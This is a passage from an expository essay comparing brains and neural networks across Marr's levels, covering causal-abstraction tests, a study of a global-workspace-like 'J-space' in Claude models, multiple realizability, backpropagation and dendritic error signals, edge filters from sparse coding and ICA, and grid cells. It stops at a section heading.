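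Suppose we propose that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. On 4 + 5 + 2, the intermediate result would be 9. On 1 + 1 + 5, it would be 2. If we take the activity that supposedly stands for 2 and put it in place of the activity for 9, the network should now answer 4, because 2 + 2 = 4. If it still answers 11, the proposal is wrong, or we have picked the wrong part of the activity. When such swaps succeed across many inputs, they show that the network uses the intermediate result, which a correlation between the activity and that result can't show.

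The weak point is the mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. A test that allows such mappings can't rule out any proposed algorithm. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can supply whatever structure the network lacks, much as someone could claim that a book in English contains a novel in French by devising a special code.

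Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which are built from weighted sums. A decent argument for the restriction is that the next layer of a network also takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can readily use any information that a linear mapping can find. But networks are not linear as a whole, and Davies and Khakzar note that earlier layers in particular may store properties in ways that a linear reading would miss. Without the restriction, however, there is no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and this dilemma gives the paper by Sutter and colleagues its title.

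Intervention can still be useful despite their result. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an added assumption about how networks encode information, and researchers can state such an assumption and look for independent evidence for it. They can also choose the mapping before testing the algorithm, and on independent grounds, so that nobody can tailor it to the result. None of this helps much with people, because no experimenter can transplant a chosen part of one brain state into another. Even when a network's procedure has been well tested, the human side of the comparison still rests mostly on response times, errors and recordings.

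### The global workspace claim

Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A few of their results enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processors, and a person can then report these results and reason with them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) report that Anthropic's Claude models have something with a similar function. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expect convergence because a common format lets a system write an intermediate result once and have many later processes read it.

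They began by measuring which internal activity tends to make the model produce each token in its vocabulary. They calculated how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the chance of producing that token, either immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand passages of text. This gave them one direction of activity per token. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these directions can describe. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and it has meaningful content only in the middle layers.

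The interventions provide stronger evidence than the measurements. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time across 50 such two-step questions. In another test, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in several questions, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

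Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8". If the direction for "spider" simply had some "8" mixed into it, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediate concepts by a separate method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space activity fixed.

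Some tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

This is good evidence about representation. The model has internal states that stand for concepts such as "spider", and many operations use them. Sutter and colleagues' objection has little force here because the directions are linear and come from general text, so nobody fitted them to the reasoning under test.

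The evidence about procedure is more limited. When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the J-space at successively deeper layers, and further interventions confirmed the order. This supports a coarse description in which the model works out the steps in sequence. But it doesn't show how the model gets from 21 to 42, just as finding that a network places numbers on a circle doesn't show whether it multiplies or averages.

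It is even less certain that the model's procedure resembles the brain's. In the theory, entry to the workspace is competitive and abrupt, and the broadcast travels through connections that loop back to earlier stages. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names, its early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network its activity mostly settled on one country or the other. This shift is abrupt, but many procedures can turn a mixed input into a definite choice, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same one as the brain. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the broadcast they observed happens in a single pass through the layers, without feedback loops, and that they found no clearly separate processors. They don't claim that the model has the theory's full architecture.

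They also recorded no brain activity. They compared a language model with a theory of the brain, and they acknowledge that not everyone accepts the theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. That probably improved the experiments, but it also means their commentary isn't an independent replication.

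Memory experiments could compare the model with people. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were detectable in the J-space at any moment, whereas dozens of words from a single category could appear there at once. Researchers could give people the same lists and check whether the same changes to a list make the task harder for both. They would need to design the task carefully, because a transformer, unlike a person who has put the list away, can look back at every earlier word in its input.

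## Convergence in physical parts (implementation level)

Two systems converge at the implementation level when similar demands have led both to have the same kind of physical parts. In a brain, the parts are cells, the synapses that connect them and the chemicals that pass between them. In a trained network, they could be the chip that runs the network or the network's own units and weights. Brains have some similarity to the units but almost none to the chip.

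### The chip or the units

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats hardware as the implementation in its entry on levels of analysis. Its examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, and neuromorphic devices, which imitate nerve cells in hardware. Ku and colleagues instead treat the network's units as the implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) does too, and also counts weights and whole layers as parts. Hamrick and Mohamed use both readings. They include the neural network in the implementation of DQN, the Atari-playing program, but treat the hardware as the implementation of DQN's visual network by itself. These uses are consistent because what counts as the implementation depends on which procedure one is asking about.

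If the implementation level means the chip, brains and AI systems have very little in common beyond their use of electrical signals. A GPU's transistors fetch numbers from memory, multiply and add them, and write the results back. The same transistors compute one layer and then the next, so no unit of the network has a permanent place on the chip, whereas a neuron is a living cell that stays where it is. Engineers can move a network to another make of chip and get nearly the same outputs, so we can learn little about the network from the chip.

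On the unit reading, both systems have many simple elements joined by connections of different strengths, and both learn by changing those strengths. This likeness is mostly not convergence, because the inventors of artificial networks modelled the units on nerve cells. According to He and colleagues, real neurons also differ from artificial units in that they exchange many chemicals, have distinct internal working parts, and come in many types. A real neuron may also respond differently to repeats of exactly the same stimulus.

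Because artificial units are so simple, describing what they do comes close to describing the algorithm. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between the implementation and algorithmic levels. A claim that a network and a brain have similar "circuits" may therefore be a claim about their algorithms.

### Multiple realizability

Many philosophers would say that two systems can have the same kind of mind even if they are made of different parts. In the 1950s, defenders of the identity theory held that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although they are unlikely to share a single kind of brain state. Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability* that the argument also drew on computing, since the same software can run on different hardware. In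 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science above physics. For example, people can pay with coins, paper or a change to a bank's records, so a law about payments isn't a law about metal or paper.

If Putnam and Fodor are right, being made of silicon does not prevent a system from sharing a function with a brain. But this gives no reason to think that any actual AI system does.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded into a journal article in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale argue that the examples are persuasive because we describe mental states in less detail than brains. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then people and octopuses both have it. Their brains look different because we describe them down to the cells. If we describe hunger in more detail, including what the animal eats and how it hunts, the mental states differ too. Many of the physical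 differences disappear when we describe brains more coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann, for example, who published a map of the cortex in 1909, compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded.

This reply faces good objections, at least as it applies to AI. *What is "the grain problem"?* asks what a coarse description of a brain would be. A function can easily be described in finer detail, from vision to colour vision to three-colour vision, but the post finds no obvious equivalent for cells. *Testing Multiple Realizability* objects that Bechtel and Mundale rely on structures that related animals inherited from a common ancestor. Testing whether a function can run on different parts requires systems that acquired it independently, and these are also the cases that matter for convergence.

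The remaining objection comes from McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. To say that a person and a neural network share a brain area, we would have to define the area entirely by what it does. The prefrontal cortex, for instance, would be whatever handles planning and control. But then a prefrontal cortex could consist of either cells or silicon, which is multiple realizability again. (Bechtel and Mundale limited their conclusion to organic life, so this is more a limit on their argument than a refutation of it.)

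Their advice to keep the level of detail constant is still useful. He and colleagues discuss image-recognition networks that rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. People and these networks perform the same function with different parts if the function is "recognise objects", but not if it is "recognise objects by their shape". Predicting how a network will classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin requires the finer description.

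Multiple realizability still leaves the parts informative. McGrath and Russin point out that people can play chess with coconuts, but someone trying to work out the rules from an ordinary set could infer from the row of identical pieces at the front that those pieces probably all move the same way. Facts about neurons could likewise help us find the procedure a brain uses, even if other parts could carry it out.

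### Backpropagation and the brain

The learning rule is the hardest case to classify. When a network makes an error, training must determine how much each weight contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem, which *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares to deciding which moves lost a game of chess. Standard deep learning solves it with backpropagation, which works backward from the output error through the layers.

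Suppose an input x passes through a weight w₁ to a middle unit h, and then through a weight w₂ to the output y:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

If x is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer was 5, the error e is 1. Backpropagation calculates how steeply half the squared error rises with each weight:

slope for w₂ = e × h = 2

slope for w₁ = e × w₂ × x = 3

Training then lowers each weight by a small multiple of its slope. With a multiple of 0.01, w₂ becomes 2.98, w₁ becomes 1.97, and the output falls to about 5.87.

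The slope for w₁ contains w₂, the strength of a connection further along. A computer can look up w₂, but a synapse has no obvious way to do so. Since synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, the error would have to return by a separate pathway whose strength kept matching w₂ as it changed. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the need for this symmetry, for global coordination and for long-range communication among the reasons to doubt that the cortex uses backpropagation.

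Timing is another difficulty. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a network can't begin the backward pass until the forward pass is complete, and it has to store its activity in the meantime. For inputs that unfold over time, it also has to go back through the whole sequence. An animal can't stop seeing while its brain does this. Francis Crick was already objecting to backpropagation as a theory of the brain in the 1980s.

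A local rule avoids these difficulties by using only what is available at the synapse. The simplest one strengthens a connection whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

change in w₁ = rate × x × h

In the example, this increases w₁, which pushes the output further above 5. The rule has no error term, so it changes helpful and harmful connections in the same way. A brain that learns difficult tasks across many layers probably needs some kind of error signal as well.

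The signal might not have to be exact. If the error returned through a pathway of strength 1 instead of 3, the slope for w₁ would come out as 1, and the weight would still move in the right direction. (In a large network, badly matched feedback could push many weights the wrong way, so a proposal has to show that this doesn't ruin learning.)

Several recent proposals put the error signal in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a network whose excitatory units have a separate dendritic compartment. The error in each dendrite is the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from nearby cells, so the signal that changes a synapse is available locally. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*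 deals with the timing problem by learning continuously, without separate phases for responding and learning.

Some evidence also comes from animals. MIT reports that neuroscientists had doubted whether living circuits were precise enough to send individual neurons their own teaching signals. To test this, researchers need to know what each neuron contributes to a task, and they usually don't. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Valerio Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by training mice on a task that the animals controlled directly with their brain activity. Signals in the dendrites differed in sign according to each neuron's role in the task, and disrupting these signals disrupted learning.

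This is good evidence against the idea that the cortex broadcasts only one general signal of success or failure. It doesn't show whether the signals equal the gradients backpropagation would calculate, or how they would pass through many layers.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative to backpropagation yet matches its combination of scale, generality and fit with current hardware. This is weak evidence about brains, because they don't run on that hardware. Nobody yet knows whether the cortex approximates backpropagation or does something quite different.

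### Which level a learning rule belongs to

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the learning procedure at the algorithmic level. Hamrick and Mohamed put Q-learning there too, but they put the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights, at the implementation level. They also mention Poggio's proposal to make learning a separate level.

Backpropagation itself seems to fit better at the algorithmic level, because different physical parts can carry it out. A person with a pencil could calculate the two slopes above and get the same result as a GPU. However, it is the procedure used to train the network, not the one the finished network runs. How the error physically reaches a connection belongs to the implementation level.

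Neurons seem to lack the means to carry out backpropagation, so the case against it in the cortex uses evidence about implementation to draw a conclusion about the algorithm. If dendrites delivered the same slopes, brains and networks would share a learning procedure despite having different parts. If dendrites delivered only a rough substitute, the shared procedure would be coarser, such as changing each connection in a direction that tends to reduce the error. That might still explain why the two develop similar features, but not why they make the same mistakes while learning.

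### How parts leave traces in the procedure

Naud and Longtin (2023), in *Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era*, note that a process under biological constraints may only approximate an ideal algorithm. One such constraint is noise. If a neuron's response varies at random, a brain can get a more reliable signal by averaging many neurons. With 100 neurons whose noise is independent, the average varies only a tenth as much as a single response. A digital chip can store a value once and read it back exactly, so a network running on one doesn't need to keep noisy copies and average them.

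Energy has a similar effect, since firing uses a lot of it and a brain can save energy by keeping most of its neurons quiet. Wiring matters because a long nerve fibre takes up space and material, whereas in most artificial networks a connection takes the same resources whichever two units it joins. Researchers can change this by giving the units positions in three-dimensional space. He and colleagues describe this as one way to encourage a network to form modules, which are groups of units that work mostly with each other.

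Experiments like this can show whether a physical difference matters at Marr's higher levels. If a network adopts a more brainlike procedure when researchers add a penalty for long connections, the lack of that penalty partly explains why its procedure originally differed from the brain's. If the procedure stays the same, that physical difference probably doesn't matter for the task.

Hardware also affects which learning procedures work well. Backpropagation succeeds partly because it suits current chips. According to *Local processors*, the communication channels on neuromorphic chips, which are more brainlike, make it hard to send errors through the whole system. This gives engineers a reason to prefer local learning rules, which are also more brainlike.

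### Inferences that need similar parts

Some predictions about AI systems would require convergence in their physical parts. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours. A language model has neither adenosine nor receptors for it, so caffeine's effect on people gives no reason to expect a similar effect on the model, however closely its representations match ours. A chatbot might write jittery prose if told it has drunk a lot of coffee, but only because people have written about what coffee does to them.

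The same goes for hormones. He and colleagues note that chemicals called neuromodulators can make one circuit perform different functions without changing its wiring. To infer something about AI from stress hormones, we would need to find something in the network that changes its processing in the same way, and matching wiring wouldn't be enough. Fatigue doesn't carry over either. A model with fixed weights that receives the same input a thousand times assigns the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Its answers may get worse in a long conversation, but then the input has changed.

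Brain damage is a more interesting case because the relevant parts are the units rather than the chemistry. People who lose much of their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic. To predict that a language model would keep its arithmetic after losing the units it uses for grammar, we would need evidence that it separates the two abilities in a similar way. Researchers can test the prediction directly by removing those units, but they have to interpret the result carefully because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

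## What edge filters in brains and networks show

Edge filters are the older of the two findings behind the argument from convergence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported them in the visual cortex of cats in 1959 and 1962, and later in monkeys. They recorded from single cells while showing the animals spots and bars of light. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, responded strongly to a bar or boundary at one orientation and hardly at all when Hubel and Wiesel turned it.

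They called a cell simple if its receptive field divided into long parallel regions, some where light excited the cell and some where light inhibited it. Complex cells also preferred one orientation but responded over a wider range of positions. They proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs whose receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up the outputs of simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position (Ringach, 2004).

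The best-known counterpart in a network comes from AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer receives input from a small square of the image, and the network applies the same sets of weights, or filters, at every position. The first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, whose weights started as random numbers. After training, many of the filters were striped patches with a single orientation, and others were coloured blobs.

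Nobody designed the stripes, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues did choose the size of the square of the image that each filter covers, so the filters are local partly by design. Convolutional networks also take their layered layout in part from Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, so some of their likeness to the brain was copied.

### The Gabor function

A Gabor function describes the shape of most edge filters well. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted one to each cell he measured in macaque monkeys:

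h(x′, y′) = A exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πfx′ + φ)

Here h is the effect of light at one point of the receptive field, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. The coordinates x′ and y′ give the point's distance from the centre of the field, across the stripes and along them. The cosine produces the stripes, and f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. The exponential is a bell-shaped envelope that makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre. Its width is σₓ across the stripes and σᵧ along them. A is the overall strength.

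Changing the phase, φ, shifts the stripes under the envelope. At a phase of 0, the field has a central stripe with flanks of the opposite sign, so it responds well to a thin line. At 90 degrees, an excitatory stripe and an inhibitory stripe meet in the middle, so it responds well to an edge. People usually call both edge filters. The filter's response to an image is the brightness at each point multiplied by h, summed over all points. At a phase of 90 degrees, an evenly grey surface gives a response of zero because the two halves cancel.

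### How sparse coding produces edge filters

Why would a visual system have such filters at all? One family of answers, efficient coding, holds that the early stages of the senses represent natural input as economically as they can. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested a version of this in which only a few units should be active for any one image. They described each image I as a weighted sum of features bᵢ, where the weight aᵢ is the activity of unit i:

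I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ(x, y)

They then looked for the features and activities that make the following cost as small as possible:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s)

The first part adds up the squared error over all the pixels, so it is small when the features reproduce the image accurately. The second part increases with the units' activity. S is a function such as the absolute value, s is a fixed scale, and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy. Suppose two units could describe a patch with activities of 1 and 0, or of 0.71 and 0.71. The squares add up to about 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first and 1.42 in the second. Minimising the total therefore favours describing the patch with one unit.

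Olshausen and Field started with 192 random features and took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. For each patch, they held the features fixed and found the activities that minimized the objective function. After every 100 patches, they adjusted the features, moving each one towards whatever the reconstruction had missed while that feature was active. The features settled after about 400,000 patches. Most were small striped regions at various positions, orientations and sizes.

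The features get their edge shape from the photographs. Where a tree trunk meets the sky, brightness changes along a whole row of neighbouring pixels. Describing that boundary pixel by pixel takes many active units, but a single feature shaped like the boundary can describe it alone. Because boundaries are common in natural scenes, features with this shape reduce the number of active units needed for many patches.

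Two comparisons support this explanation. Principal components analysis, an older method, finds features that capture as much of the variation in brightness as possible and whose activities are uncorrelated. On the same kind of patches, it gives broad patterns that cover the whole square. These patterns look the same after the images are scrambled in a way that keeps the correlations between pairs of pixels but destroys the edges, so the method evidently wasn't picking up the edges.

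Olshausen and Field also ran their sparse coding method on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few scattered bright pixels, gratings from images built from a few extended gratings, and Gabor functions from images built from Gabor functions. So sparse coding has no particular preference for edges, and it learns edge filters from natural images because those images are full of edges.

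### How independent component analysis produces them

*The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) starts from a question asked by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow: why do we have edge detectors? Barlow's answer was roughly that edges are suspicious coincidences. When brightness changes at twenty points in a line, something in the world has probably caused all twenty changes, so a single unit can represent them all.

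Independent component analysis (ICA) turns this into a calculation. It multiplies the pixels of a patch, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a list of outputs:

u = Wx

Each row of W is one filter. The method looks for weights that make the outputs as close as possible to statistically independent, which would mean that

p(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) × p(u₂) × … × p(uₙ)

so that knowing some outputs tells you nothing about the others. This asks for more than a lack of correlation. Two filters may both respond strongly to grass and weakly to sky, with no relation between the signs of their responses. Their outputs are then uncorrelated, but the strength of one still helps to predict the strength of the other.

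Bell and Sejnowski's network learns edge filters by adjusting its weights so that its outputs together carry as much information about the image patch as they can. Each output passes through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between fixed limits. Outputs that repeat each other waste capacity, so training reduces the overlap between them. In the 1996 conference version, some of the filters were Gabor-like and resembled Olshausen and Field's, and their outputs were sparser than those of principal components.

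That resemblance is partly to be expected. Mixing several independent signals generally gives something closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so a search for independent outputs tends to move away from the bell curve. With natural images, that means moving towards sparse outputs, which are usually near zero and occasionally large. Because the two methods tend to favor similar outputs, their agreement shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

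### What follows from the variety of objectives

AlexNet is a better second case, since its training objective scored it on naming the object in a photograph and did not explicitly reward sparseness or independence. Networks trained without labels, for example to match two crops of the same photograph, also develop edge filters. So does Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model, in which higher stages predict the activity of lower ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the edge filters of convolutional networks as a prediction of efficient coding that holds "suspiciously well". It also cites evidence that similarities between networks in general may come from structure in the data.

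If reconstructing an image, naming what is in it and predicting activity all lead to edge filters, then we can't tell from the filters which of these a system was doing. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten networks trained to name objects develop edge filters, and so do nine in ten trained to reconstruct images. Finding edge filters in an unknown network would then leave the odds between those two kinds of training unchanged.

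Edge filters are good evidence of shared image statistics and broad limits on these systems, but poor evidence of a shared goal. All of the systems receive natural images, or photographs of much the same world. They also all work under some limit, though the limits differ. Sparse coding penalizes activity, ICA has no spare outputs for redundant information, and AlexNet has to distinguish a thousand categories using 96 first-layer filters.

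### How well the predicted filters fit real cells

The filters also match the brain less closely than they appear to in pictures. Ringach tested the match by showing anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of random gratings and working out each simple cell's receptive field from the gratings that tended to precede its firing. He made 107 measurements and threw out 37, mainly because the eyes might have moved, which left 70 cells. A shift of a thirtieth of a degree is enough to ruin the result.

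For each cell, he multiplied the envelope's two widths by the frequency of the stripes to get σₓf and σᵧf. These two numbers describe a filter's shape regardless of its size, position or orientation. A filter with both numbers near zero is a blob with no clear stripes, and larger values of σₓf mean more stripes. The real cells spread out along a curve, from blobs to fields with several stripes.

The filters predicted by ICA and sparse coding differed from those of real cells. The ICA filters were nearly all the same shape apart from size, position and orientation. The sparse coding filters varied more, but most filters from both methods had more stripes than the real cells, and neither method produced many of the blob-like fields that are common in monkeys. There was a hint of the extra stripes in Olshausen and Field's own figures. Their features responded to a range of stripe widths averaging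 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and in a Gabor function a narrower range goes with more stripes.

One detail that did match was phase, which tended to be near 90 degrees in both the sparse-coding filters and the macaque cells with the sharpest tuning.

Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory, because the predictions depend on the choice of images, how they are prepared, and the details of the algorithm. He also raised the possibility that simple cells don't serve to represent the whole image. Later work partly justified his caution. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer published a version of sparse coding that limits the number of active units rather than total activity, and it reproduced the full variety of shapes seen in simple-cell receptive fields. But its learning rule requires each connection to have information about the receptive fields of many distant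 units, and it is unclear how a synapse would get that information.

Changing the form of the limit while keeping the same goal was enough to remove most of the mismatch. This fits the view that the filters reflect limits more than goals, but it is weaker support than a prediction made in advance, because Rehn and Sommer knew what shapes they had to match. These results also don't show how well AlexNet's filters fit the cells, since Ringach compared the cells with two theories of coding and not with a trained classifier.

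### Marr's complaint, and his own theory

In *Vision*, Marr suggested that recordings from simple and complex cells reveal little about how a visual system could find edges or what it would gain by finding them, except through rather general arguments from economy and redundancy. In the book's epilogue, he rejected Barlow's claim that describing what single nerve cells do is enough to understand the nervous system, because such a description leaves out the computational level.

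Research on efficient coding later developed the exception Marr allowed. Olshausen and Field stated a problem and showed that edge filters are a good solution to it, so their model is normative, and it is better than anything Marr had to go on in the 1970s. But it justifies edge filters by how efficiently they encode images. It doesn't address what an animal does with edges once it has them, which was the question Marr cared about.

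In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) started from the purpose of early vision, which they took to be describing the image so that later stages can work out the surfaces in view, including their lighting, orientation and distance. Shadows, creases, markings and the borders of objects all produce changes in brightness at definite places, so the first job is to find those changes.

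An edge is where brightness changes fastest. In a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90, 90, the steps between neighbours are 0, 10, 30, 30, 10, 0, and the differences between those steps are 10, 20, 0, −20, −10. The last list passes through zero at the middle of the edge, a point Marr and Hildreth called a zero-crossing. Real images are noisy and have detail at many scales, so Marr and Hildreth first blurred the image by several amounts. They used a bell-shaped (Gaussian) blur because it gives the best compromise between keeping edges in place and restricting the scale of the detail.

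Marr and Hildreth showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a single round filter can find zero-crossings at every orientation, so the first stage needs no edge filters. Their theory treats zero-crossings that coincide across different amounts of blur as one physical edge.

Marr and Hildreth suggested that the round receptive fields of cells on the way from the eye to the cortex do the filtering, and that some simple cells then detect a zero-crossing between neighbouring fields. Such a simple cell would respond only if a cell that prefers light and a neighbour that prefers dark are both active, and a row of these pairs would give it a preferred orientation. They denied that these simple cells could be linear filters, which only multiply and add. A linear filter for bars responds more to a bright edge than to a dim bar, so its response doesn't establish that a bar is there.

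The details of Marr's theory have not held up well. Ringach describes simple cells as behaving largely like linear filters. Marr also hoped that zero-crossings preserve all the information in an image, but according to the textbook *Wavelets*, the precise version of that conjecture is not true in general. The theory is still useful to compare with sparse coding. Both start from the same striped receptive fields, but sparse coding treats a simple cell's response as a quantity in an economical description of the image, while Marr's theory treats it as indicating an edge in the world.

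### The verdict at each level

At Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves, edge filters support the modest claim that brains and image networks both have to represent natural images under constraints, but not that they share the goal of recognising objects or any other goal.

The case for convergence is strongest at the level of representation, if we consider only the first stage. Both brains and networks have local, oriented, striped filters, and the networks developed theirs through training without anyone specifying them. But the simple theories were wrong about how many filters of each shape macaques have.

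Similar edge filters are weak evidence of a similar procedure, even within the first stage. AlexNet computes a filter's response in one pass, by multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero. In Olshausen and Field's network, units with overlapping features suppress one another until their activities settle. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extends this approach to codes with more features than are needed to represent an image. Many combinations of features can then describe the same patch, and competition between the units selects one. The differences grow in later stages. Networks with good edge filters can still classify by texture, so sharing a first stage with human vision does not ensure that they recognise a cat the way we do.

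Cells and chips both produce edge filters, so the filters are not evidence that brains and networks have similar parts. Hardware did have a small effect on AlexNet's filters. Krizhevsky and his colleagues split the network across two graphics chips, with few connections between the halves, and in every run the filters on one chip came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured.

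### The case for reading more into it

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, think similar images don't fully explain the match. Evolution, growth and local changes at synapses produced the brain under tight energy limits, while backpropagation produced the networks with ample computing power. If such different processes produce the same result, they argue, a constraint that doesn't depend on the material must be shaping both. They propose that this constraint is pressure to predict by compressing in changing surroundings, where shortcuts that work in only one setting become inefficient.

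Edge filters may also be just the most visible part of a similarity that extends to later stages of visual processing. Networks trained to recognise objects predict a substantial part of the activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. Early layers tend to fit early visual areas best, and late layers tend to fit late ones best.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that shared images, tasks and architecture are a strong rival explanation. They propose testing between the two by keeping the data and architecture fixed, varying the kinds of change a network is exposed to in training, and checking whether its similarity to the brain changes by more than its accuracy would explain. Edge filters can't settle the question because both explanations predict them.

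Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give the more cautious reading in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They cite the standard explanation for why humans, mice and various models all have edge detectors, which is that these are the best way to break down natural images when energy is limited. But they expect systems to be alike only as far as their constraints overlap. The overlap is large near the input, because all these systems receive light from the same sort of world. There is less reason to expect overlap further in, where what a system needs to do begins to matter.

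Even if Dittrich and Kinne are right, the constraint they describe concerns how a system represents its surroundings, not which goals it has. Compressing and predicting well is useful for almost any goal. For example, a cat and the mouse it is hunting both have edge filters, though their goals are opposed.

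## What grid cells in brains and networks show

Edge filters get much of their shape from the edges in the images that brains and networks receive. Grid cells look like a stronger case for convergence, because neither an animal's surroundings nor its path contains a hexagonal pattern for the cells to copy. They are also in the entorhinal cortex, many processing stages beyond the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded. If a network develops the same hexagonal pattern, the similarity probably comes from how the system processes its input, not just from the input itself.

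### Grid cells in animals

Torkel Hafting and colleagues described the lattice in rats in 2005. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the attempts since then to explain why a brain would have such cells. They pick out four features that an explanation should cover:

1. Each grid cell fires at a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice.
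2. Grid cells come in modules. The cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated, and the shifted copies together cover the whole floor.
3. One animal has a handful of modules, each with its own lattice.
4. Each module has partner cells that fire on its lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from rats and mice, including the studies that Dorrell and Whittington cite for the modules and the heading-tuned partners. Researchers have also reported grid cells in bats, and in monkeys, where the lattice covers the places the animal looks at. The evidence from people is thinner and mostly concerns the first feature. In 2013 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported grid-like firing in single neurons of patients with medically implanted brain electrodes as they moved through a virtual environment. Brain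 scans have also picked up signals that look like the combined activity of many grid cells. Anyone who says that networks share grid cells with human minds is therefore partly assuming that human grid cells are like those of rats.

Most neuroscientists think that grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. From a starting point x₀, the estimate after t steps is

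xₜ = x₀ + Δx₁ + Δx₂ + … + Δxₜ

Errors in the steps add up too, so path integration works best over short journeys, as *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* points out. Damage to the entorhinal cortex makes animals worse at path integration, but such damage affects many kinds of cell. In 2018, Mariana Gil and colleagues ran a more precise test, removing one type of glutamate receptor from this part of the brain in mice. This disrupted the grid cells' firing while other spatial cells kept working, and the mice got worse at path integration. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* analyses recordings from mice running on a wheel, which provide another hint. The position that the grid cells represented kept moving although the mouse stayed where it was.

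### Why a modular code suits path integration

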